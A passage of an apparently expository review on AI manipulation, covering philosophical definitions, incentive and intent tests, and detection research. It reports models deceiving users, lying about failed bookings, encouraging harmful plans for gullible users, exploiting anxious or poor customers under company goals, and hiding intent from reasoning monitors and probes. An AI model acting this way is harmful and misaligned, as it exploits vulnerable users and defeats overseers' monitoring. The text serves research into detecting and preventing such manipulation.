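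A defender could plausibly reply that the photograph improves the smoker's reasoning by helping her appreciate a risk she had known only as a statistic. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are part of good reasoning, and Noggle observes that this is close to the question the theory was supposed to answer. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" also leaves the matter open, as he thinks it should. He does offer a useful sign of manipulation, since people who discover it often feel betrayed, with good reason. The smoker would hardly feel betrayed by the warning, but the user who bought a security plan against an imaginary intruder probably would.

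Massimo Renzo, another philosopher whom Noggle discusses, argues that manipulators exploit people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons for acting. The donor who accepts that only a selfish person would cancel may reason well from that premise. But people have several kinds of reasons. A reply that shames her into giving might bring her closer to what morality recommends while making her ignore her overdraft, so the theory needs to specify which kind of reason counts.

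### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define hidden influence as influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Suppose an app learns that a user is loneliest after eleven at night and sends its subscription offer then. The offer may be accurate and her wish for company may be reasonable, but she has no way of knowing why the offer arrived at that hour. Most other theories have trouble explaining what is wrong here. The example is plausible. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* cites a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements.

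Covertness also helps to separate manipulation from coercion. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes a dilemma about influence that the target can see. If she goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring the influence to be hidden avoids both problems.

Klenk nevertheless rejects the requirement, partly because of open guilt trips. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike has not hidden what he wants or how he is trying to get it.

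Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of many, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything. They also say that once people notice an influence, they can take it into account like any other, but noticing doesn't always help. In one of Dunstan's examples, Megan flirts with a shop assistant in front of her boyfriend, Darcy, and winks at him. Darcy knows that she is only trying to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises exactly what the advertisers are doing but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

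Some philosophers require only that manipulators hide their intention, but this requirement does not cover Mike or Noggle's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a target who notices the trick has not been manipulated. Whether a salesman manipulates people would then depend partly on how alert or lucky his customers are. The theory might also imply that victims are at fault for not noticing, and lead governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can answer part of this because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, so a salesman whose trick fails has still attempted to manipulate. But Mike doesn't attempt concealment, so he still isn't a manipulator on their account.

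It seems better to treat covertness as something that makes manipulation worse and harder to resist than as a requirement. If it were a requirement, as the theory holds, a company could stop its chatbot's cancellation message from being manipulative by adding the line "We wrote this to make you feel guilty about leaving". The disclosure might weaken the guilt, but it would not make it any more deserved.

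### Trickery

Noggle's standard for fitting emotions comes from a theory of this kind. His 1996 paper defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. Barnhill's version adds that this typically goes against the person's self-interest. Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is the classic manipulator on these theories, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a jealousy that nothing in his situation justifies.

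The trickery theory also accounts for the smoking warning and the open guilt trip. A smoker's fear of lung disease suits her situation, so the warning photograph isn't manipulative. If a guilt trip makes someone feel more guilt than she deserves, it is manipulative whether or not she realizes what is happening.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an emotion is deserved. In his 1996 paper, Noggle used the manipulator's own standards, while others use objective ones. Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents, so by his own standards he is helping her feel what she should, and isn't manipulating her. But if an adult can in fact take a holiday in New York without wronging her parents, Mike is manipulating her by objective standards. The same problem arises with the preacher if she believes her own sermons. Objective standards are easier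 to apply to a chatbot, because it is unclear whether a chatbot regards any emotion as deserved.

Emotional blackmail is the main counterexample to the view that manipulation must induce a faulty state of mind. If Irving threatens to sulk and means it, Tonya's belief about what he will do is true, and it is appropriate for her to be upset about losing a friend. Nothing about her state of mind is faulty, but most people would call his threat manipulative.

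In a 2025 book, Noggle extends his theory to cover such cases, arguing that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The mistake may be adopting a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgment. Cohen questions whether pressure works this way. Someone whose partner nags her all evening may sensibly decide to give in because some peace is worth more to her than winning the argument. She has then acted on her better judgment, but the nagging still seems manipulative.

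### Pressure

A pressure theory counts nagging and emotional blackmail as manipulation even if they don't cause the target to make a mistake. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver held that influence becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

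A companion chatbot could apply this kind of pressure by telling a user, "If you log off now, I won't talk to you tomorrow." Most people could easily accept that, but it may be close to coercion for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

Not all manipulation involves pressure, because Iago tricks Othello without attaching any penalty to his choices. Noggle notes that most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Even so, the theory looks too broad, because a gym that charges for missed classes puts pressure on its members, and so does a friend who honestly says she would be hurt if you missed her wedding.

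In 1978, Joel Rudinow argued that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator believes will make the person unable to resist. The gym charges everyone the same fee, whereas the threat of silence works mainly on lonely users. Rudinow's final definition has two branches, deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It covers many more cases than a definition based on trickery or pressure alone, but it does not explain what the two branches have in common.

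### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's theory is about how the manipulator chooses a method. On his definition, someone manipulates if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons she has for it. Klenk first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because people kept picturing manipulators as lazy, when many plan very carefully.

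The theory fits software that optimises for a result well. Klenk's example is YouTube's system for choosing the next video, which he describes as optimising for a goal with no constraint on how it does so. If an extremist video will keep a viewer watching, the system offers it, whether or not she has any reason to watch it. The system doesn't have to hide anything, tell her anything false or threaten her.

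The theory also has surprising results. In an example Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. Klenk counts her as a manipulator. Suppose a note-taking app tests ten replies on users who want to cancel and keeps the one that retains the most users, which happens to be "You opened your notes on 200 days last year, and you can't export them." This is true and relevant, and the user can check it. On Klenk's theory it is still manipulation, because the company would have sent an insult if insults had retained more users.

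A user who receives this reply has little to complain about, but the way the company chooses its messages should worry her, because it could easily lead the company to use Reply B next month. Klenk's test therefore seems more useful for judging a system than a single reply.

Klenk acknowledges that his theory could label too many generative AI systems manipulative, and that revealing reasons needs a more exact account. As a first step, he suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one the influencer would have chosen to reveal reasons. In the note-taking example, these may well be the same reply. If so, the message would not count as manipulative under this comparison, even though it does under his definition.

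### A three-way definition for language agents

One response to all these counterexamples is to join several tests with "or". Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind did this for language agents, meaning AI systems that act only by producing text. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, they call a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and the response results from any of the following:

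- the communication has bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she has adopted a faulty mental state;
- she is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost if she doesn't do what it says.

Kenton and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad. It includes graphic images of the dangers of smoking, even when they do the viewer good, as well as stories that play on the emotions, jokes that depend on briefly misleading the listener, and any entertainment with an unexpected plot twist. They suggest that some of these might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They accept the remaining breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about each of these behaviours and then decide what to do about it.

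That policy is reasonable for a first search but not for accusing anybody. The definition may also be too narrow in places. Kenton and colleagues list peer pressure among their examples. But if the user's friends really would disapprove of her choice, she has no false belief, and the penalty would come from them, not the system. Only the first of the three conditions could cover this case, and it is the vaguest. The definition also requires the person to respond, so it leaves out attempts that fail.

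### The same replies under each test

The table applies the tests to six replies, assuming that each reply worked and that the company benefited. "Bypassing" is used in its looser sense of influence by something other than reasons, and "trickery" is judged by objective standards.

| Reply and circumstances | Bypassing | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference | Three-way definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
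| "Your password appeared in a data leak last week. Change it today." True, and the company chose it to inform her. | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Someone could be reading your messages right now. Upgrade before it's too late." The company has no evidence of this. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "After a year of my help, you're leaving? Yes, I'm trying to make you feel guilty." | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
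| A vivid, accurate description of dying from lung disease, for a smoker who knows the risks. | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on why the company chose it | Yes |
| "If you log off now, I won't talk to you tomorrow." The threat is real. | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You opened your notes on 200 days last year, and you can't export them." True, but the company chose it only because it keeps subscribers. | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

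The accurate leak warning is not manipulative under any of the tests. The reply that invents an intruder is manipulative under all of them except the pressure test, and few philosophers treat pressure as a complete theory of manipulation. But a reader who saw only these two replies could not tell which one was manipulative without finding out whether the leak happened and whether there was any sign of an intruder.

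For the other four replies, the label depends on the theory. The open guilt trip is manipulative unless manipulation has to be hidden. The smoking description is manipulative if any influence without reasons counts, and the three-way definition includes it for the same reason. The threat of silence is manipulative if pressure is enough. The reply about notes is manipulative only under Klenk's theory, and applying that theory requires the company's test records as well as the conversation. Two people who label these replies differently may therefore both have read them correctly.

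Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will work. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the target. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence. For applied ethics, Barnhill more practically advises identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the open guilt trip, that feature is the user's undeserved guilt. People can agree that a subscriber owes a chatbot no apology for leaving, even if they disagree about whether to call the message manipulation.

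## Whether a model needs a motive or an intention to manipulate

Suppose a man cries when his girlfriend says she is leaving, and she feels so guilty that she stays. Most people would say that he manipulated her only if he cried to make her stay. Many definitions of human manipulation, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, require intent for this reason. The requirement excludes accidents and helps settle who is to blame.

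A definition of manipulation that requires intent is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a person. Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and asking a model what it is trying to do doesn't help much because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, we wouldn't know whether to trust the answer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent and leaving it out. If a definition requires intent, people need a way to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on one. But a definition without intent may count flukes, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training and never repeats.

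Intent, like Klenk's indifference test, matters more for judging a system than for judging a single reply. If a chatbot shames users by accident, removing the offending phrase may be enough, but one that pursues renewals by whatever works may well find another tactic.

### What could replace intent

Kenton and colleagues' three-way definition replaces intent with a requirement that the person's response benefits the system. They include this condition to capture manipulation that the system's objective encourages and to exclude mistakes. Developers usually know what objective they gave a model, whereas it is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator. If the subscription app's developer trains its chatbot to retain subscribers, a user who stays out of shame raises the chatbot's score, so Reply B meets the condition.

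Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that the objective doesn't explain everything a model does. Models learn to imitate human writing, which includes novels full of manipulative characters. A chatbot may therefore guilt-trip a user because people in its training text did so in similar conversations, even if it gains nothing when the user gives in. The benefit condition would miss this case, although the user would read the same words as if the chatbot stood to gain.

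"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" suggests looking at the whole training process for incentives. Informally, training creates an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the model's reward or reduces its error. The paper separates this from intent, which it attributes to a system if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A model can therefore have an incentive to shame users without planning anything.

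On the philosopher Marcia Baron's account, a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale fits this description, even if he thinks he is just being persistent. Baron was writing about people, and her account still requires an aim, so it doesn't remove the difficulty of attributing aims to a model.

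The idea of intent applies easily to companies. A company that tells its chatbot to keep subscribers, and never checks how the chatbot does it, has an aim and is reckless about the means. Another might intend the manipulation outright and write "make them feel guilty" in the system prompt. Companies also leave evidence of their aims in prompts, emails and test results. But a company's intent can't be the whole test, because a model may manipulate people when nobody wanted it to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulating generative AI, argues that manipulation can emerge from design choices and training without the model "intending" it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for a system's safety, whatever we say about the system's own intent.

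### Drawing an incentive as a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decisions could affect what it is trained to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for other relevant facts. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the node's value is available to the system when it decides.

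Suppose a developer rewards a companion chatbot for long sessions, and a user types that she is going to bed. The diagram might contain these paths:

- her message → the reply
- the reply → her guilt about leaving → session length
- the reply → her interest in the conversation → session length

The reply is the decision and session length is the utility. Her message, guilt and interest are structure nodes.

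The chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on her guilt if changing her guilt is one of the ways in which its best reply affects the reward. To check this, we keep the best reply but give her the guilt she would have felt after some other reply, *d*. Let U be session length, G(*d*) her guilt after reply *d*, and *c* what the chatbot knows when it replies. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing replies, there is some *d* for which

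E[U with guilt set to G(*d*) | *c*] ≠ E[U | *c*].

Suppose the chatbot can send only two replies. After "Good night", the user stays for one more minute on average. After "You're leaving already? Did I do something wrong?", she stays for nine. If she received the second reply but felt only as guilty as she would have after "Good night", she would stay for three minutes, because she would still stop to answer the question. Her guilt therefore accounts for six of the nine minutes, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it.

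Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. A developer can therefore spot the risk before collecting any data. But the path shows only that an incentive is possible, and the size of the incentive depends on numbers like those above. The developer also has to draw the right diagram, which is difficult because a person's guilt, beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

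If the developer instead rewarded the chatbot for factual accuracy, checked against a reference work, her guilt would no longer affect the reward. But Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed that removing an incentive does not rule out influence as a side effect.

A model may have an incentive to manipulate and not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little data or training, a model that isn't capable enough, and a training process that settled on another strategy. The companion chatbot, for example, might never have tried a guilt appeal during training, and so never have received the extra reward for one. Finding out whether it acts on the incentive requires examining its behaviour.

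### Removing the benefit to test for intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. But he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

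The test for intention is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. By their definition, the model intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend "apple".

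A tester could do something similar with the companion chatbot by telling it that the user will stay for another hour no matter what it replies. The tester could also remove the reward for long sessions, or arrange for the user to see the reply only after she has logged off. If the guilt appeals disappear under these conditions and return under normal ones, they are unlikely to be random.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, ran controlled tests of this sort on 18 models. They studied deception in simple two-player games, not emotional manipulation. A model chose option A or B and then sent the other player a message, which could misstate its choice. Nobody told it to deceive. In the main version, the players competed for points and the message arrived before the other player chose, so a false message could help the model win points.

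Taylor and Bergen tested whether models still misstated their choice in a game when doing so was useless. In one version, they set every payoff to zero, so a false message could bring no benefit. In another, the other player chose before the message arrived, so the message could not influence that choice. They ran each version 144 times per model. In each comparison, 11 of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly less often when it could not help them. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the effect of payoffs remained significant in only four models. The results suggest that false messages often depended on whether they could be useful, but many models did not show this pattern.

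Taylor and Bergen decline to infer intentions from this. They compare the models to birds that feign injury to lure predators away from a nest. Such birds may behave deceptively without intending to deceive. The comparison seems right for their experiment, and it also shows that the behavioural test uses a weak notion of intent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test may attribute intent to almost any system that adapts when its circumstances change.

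The test can also miss behaviour that a reward produced. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and ran to the end. By the test, it did not intend to get the coin. A chatbot could likewise learn guilt appeals because they prolong sessions, then use them out of habit on users who were staying anyway. By the test, it would not intend to prolong those sessions, even though the reward for long sessions caused the habit.

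Another difficulty is that guaranteeing an outcome in a prompt may change something else. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test leads to the conclusion that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. Telling a companion chatbot that "the user will stay anyway" could cause a similar problem, for instance by making the user sound lonely.

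*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) varies the instructions instead of the outcome. It compares a seller model under four prompts: one with no special instructions, one telling it to get a buyer to a house showing "at all costs", one telling it to lie, and one telling it to be honest. The comparison can separate the effect of an instructed goal from the effect of the task, but it provides less evidence about what a model would aim at if nobody gave it a goal.

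### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early demonstration that training can produce targeted manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected ratings of the new version, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

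The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Simulated users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate or deceive, but the users tended to reward it when it did.

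Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them, and played down the risks when users were undecided. It told people that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling.

In those runs, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by limiting such users to a small minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving most other users appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

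This selectivity is strong evidence that the bad behaviour was not accidental, since the model behaved badly where that earned approval and mostly behaved well elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the model may only have learned a rule linking certain descriptions to certain replies. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour triggered only by a particular cue. The reply is equally dangerous to a susceptible user whether it comes from a rule or a plan.

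Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) often showed no increase after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same on these tests as the original model.

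The main weakness is the simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The conversations were also very short. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by current standards. The training method is realistic, however. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy as an example of the risks.

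### When the company supplies the goal

A company can also steer a model through the system prompt, without any training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how 15 models respond to a one-sentence goal there. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to accept a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund, and recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal. They then told the model to get the customer to choose the other option. Because the model had clearly preferred the option it first recommended, they could attribute a rise in recommendations of the other to the company's instruction.

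Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% to 54.1%.

The researchers also varied one sentence in the customer's message. For example, some customers said money was extremely tight, while otherwise identical customers said it was not an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, as when a model recommended the smaller voucher because things were "tight". In the open-source models, the company's goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the others, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or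 money worries in this way.

The basic instruction only named the option to promote and did not mention using anxiety or poverty. A company that wrote it could truthfully say that it never intended to exploit anyone. Baron's account handles this case well, because the company had an aim and left the method to a model it could have tested first.

Someone who reads only the conversation may be unable to tell that the company had a goal. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish replies that pushed an option because the model was told to from replies that pushed one without instruction. They measured how often a detector ranked an instructed reply above an uninstructed one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 94.9% when the company stated its goal openly in the prompt. When the prompt also told the model to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell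 to 61.2%, and to 53.3% for models that were not in the training data. Two human readers did little better, correctly classifying 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 replies with hidden goals.

Including hidden goals in the training data raised the score from 53.3% to 84.3%, so the replies contain some clues. But detectors for exploitation scored about 90% on replies with hidden goals, even though they had trained only on replies with open ones. Readers and detectors can therefore often recognise the tactic without knowing the motive, which is a practical reason not to make motive part of the definition. An investigator who wants to establish the motive would do better to get the system prompt. The experiment used invented customers and single replies, so it measured propensity, not efficacy.

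### Looking for the aim inside the model

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. A plan to manipulate someone might appear in this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, reports that the reasoning of misbehaving models often describes the misbehavior, but warns that this may not last. For example, training might shorten the reasoning, or models might learn that someone is monitoring it.

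Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning of a model they had trained with 10% susceptible users. They gave it the same user twice, changing only the character traits. Its reasoning sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate the susceptible version, but almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained the model on reasoning text, so training on replies alone had distorted its reasoning too. They call this "motivated reasoning" but draw no firm conclusion about intent, because earlier research had found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

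Later work found the same two patterns in cases of concealment. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that wrote in its reasoning that it was hiding information from the user, planned a cover story and expressed satisfaction at the result. In another case, the reasoning contained no such admission and described the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A monitor looking for a stated plan would catch the first case but could easily miss the second. Reasoning text can also make a monitor less accurate. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), some monitors correctly flagged a bad answer when they saw it alone, but accepted it after reading the model's justification.

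The reasoning is still more informative than the answer alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models given misleading hints. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8%, neither did. These figures concern hints in test questions, and the rates for manipulation could be quite different.

For cases that leave no trace in the text, researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one associated with deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested a probe for deceptive intent on two specially trained models. The probe clearly distinguished one of them from an ordinary model, but not the other, which represented its hostile behaviour as justified. A monitor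 that reads a model's reasoning can have the same difficulty.

A probe may also be detecting something other than intent to deceive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) proposes testing probes on models that say false things without trying to fool anyone, for example by being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant or joining a game of "Wrong Answers Only". A probe that flags deception in these cases has probably learned to recognise falsehood rather than intent. It would be of little use against the companion chatbot's "Did I do something wrong?", which contains no falsehood.

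## Classifying manipulative tactics in written and spoken dialogue

A text classifier is a program that labels passages, for example as "manipulative" or "not manipulative". To build one, researchers turn a definition into a list of tactics, ask people to label dialogues, and prompt or train a model to reproduce the labels. They then count how often the model and the labellers disagree. A model that reproduces bad labels perfectly is still a bad detector, so defining the tactics and labelling the dialogues well matter as much as the model.

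### From a definition to labelled dialogues

Much of the research on this task uses one dataset, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. The paper defines mental manipulation as using language to "influence, alter, or control" someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This is broader than the working definition because it doesn't mention exploitation or what the person would otherwise have done. It arguably covers an honest salesman who changes a customer's mind with accurate facts and earns a commission.

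The labels have three levels: whether a dialogue is manipulative, which technique the manipulator uses, and which vulnerability the technique targets. There are 11 techniques:

- denial, evasion, feigning innocence and rationalization;
- playing the victim, and playing the servant (presenting a selfish aim as service to a nobler cause);
- shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger and accusation;
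- persuasion or seduction.

The five vulnerabilities are naivety, dependency, over-responsibility, over-intellectualization (assuming that hurtful behaviour must have a good reason) and low self-esteem. They need a label separate from the technique because one technique can exploit several of them. For example, an accusation of selfishness might work on someone who takes the blame for everything or someone who depends on the accuser.

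"Persuasion or seduction" is the most common technique in the dataset. Its definition covers charm, emotional appeals and even "logical reasoning", if the speaker uses them to make others lower their defences. Some dialogues may therefore count as manipulative partly because a character argued well.

Manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, so Wang and colleagues searched for it in a collection of more than 220,000 exchanges from 617 films. They gathered 175 phrases, such as "you are too sensitive" and "know your place", from websites about manipulative people, and kept dialogues that closely matched one. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to flag dialogues. They checked 1,378 of the selected dialogues and found that only 464 were manipulative. They then trained a smaller classifier on the checked dialogues and used it to pick the ones most likely to be manipulative from the rest.

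This selection makes the dataset easier to classify than real dialogue in one respect, because manipulation that neither the phrase list nor GPT-4 flagged never reached the labellers. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often a classifier would miss such manipulation.

Seventeen college students did the labelling, with three for each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative gave a kappa of 0.596. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

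kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If labellers would agree on 50% of dialogues by chance but agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Researchers usually call this level of agreement moderate, and Wang and colleagues expected no higher because the task is so subjective.

All three labellers agreed on 2,915 dialogues and called 2,016 of them manipulative. At least two labellers chose the same technique for 1,748 of those 2,016, but the same vulnerability for only 605. The difference makes sense because labellers can see a technique in the speaker's words, but may learn little about the listener's weaknesses from a short exchange.

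The students also described problems that a kappa score doesn't show. After long sessions, they began to see manipulation in too many dialogues. In some scenes both characters were manipulating each other, so it was hard to pick out a victim. Other scenes came from well-known films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, and a labeller who had seen the film might know what a character intended.

### Counting the errors

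Researchers describe a classifier's errors with two figures. Recall is the share of manipulative items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulative. Neither figure is very informative alone, since a classifier can reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 583 dialogues whose labellers had all agreed. It flagged 272 of the 399 manipulative dialogues, a recall of 68%, and 73 of the 184 harmless ones, for a precision of 79%. Its accuracy was 66%, slightly below the 68% that a program would get by flagging every dialogue. Giving GPT-4 Turbo three labelled examples raised its accuracy to 72%.

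In a separate test on all 899 harmless dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 as manipulative. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 flagged 895 and 879, so they hardly distinguished harmless dialogues from manipulative ones. *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), an account of the research from Dartmouth, where most of the team worked, says the models tended to treat foul language and general toxicity as manipulation. The team noticed this pattern while using the models and did not count errors separately for rude and polite dialogues. They had also softened much of the profanity to protect the labellers, so the original scripts might have caused even more false alarms.

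The reverse error, missing manipulation that is present, matters more for chatbots. In one of the team's examples, a customer waiting for a refund tells an employee, "I know your manager. Her name is Jordan, right?" GPT-4 did not detect the manipulation in this veiled threat, which contains no rude words.

Training Llama 2 on existing datasets of hate speech, offensive language and mental distress barely improved its detection of manipulation, while training it on the MentalManip dataset raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%. Naming the technique was harder than detecting manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the dialogues in which someone played the victim, but it applied that label to so many other dialogues that only 6% of its labels were correct.

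### Better prompts and better training

Some later methods change what the model does before it answers, without changing the model itself. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read the whole dialogue and summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve. They then gave it the dialogue again, with both summaries, and asked whether anyone was being manipulative. Missed manipulative dialogues fell from 187 to 130, false alarms rose from 96 to 110, and accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6%.

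In a check of 50 manipulative dialogues, 82% of the summaries identified the right manipulator. But the method also made GPT-4 more likely to label any dialogue manipulative, and it flagged about 41% of the harmless ones. Ma and colleagues think these false positives are worth accepting where early detection protects someone's mental health, but a company scanning millions of ordinary replies would get too many of them.

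In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of naming the tactics in group conversations. They took 220 dialogues from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, half of them manipulative. Five students labelled each dialogue, and their agreement was only 0.429 (kappa). The SELF-PERCEPT prompt has the model first list what each person says and does, including any mismatch between the two, and then infer the person's attitude and name the tactic.

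With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 42% accurate, compared with 27% for a plain prompt and 39% for a prompt with examples. A three-point gain over the best alternative is weak evidence on 220 dialogues, and recall fell from 31% with the plain prompt to 20%. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.37, but the reported precision and recall would give 0.24, so the scores may be averaged across tactics in different ways. The result on MentalManip is more convincing, with 45% accuracy against 35% for the best alternative prompt.

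Another approach, called distillation, trains a small model with help from a large one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, first made more training data. They used a large Llama 3 model to combine pairs of dialogues with the same label into new dialogues that should keep that label. Three people checked 200 of the new dialogues, and at least two of them agreed that the label still fitted in 186.

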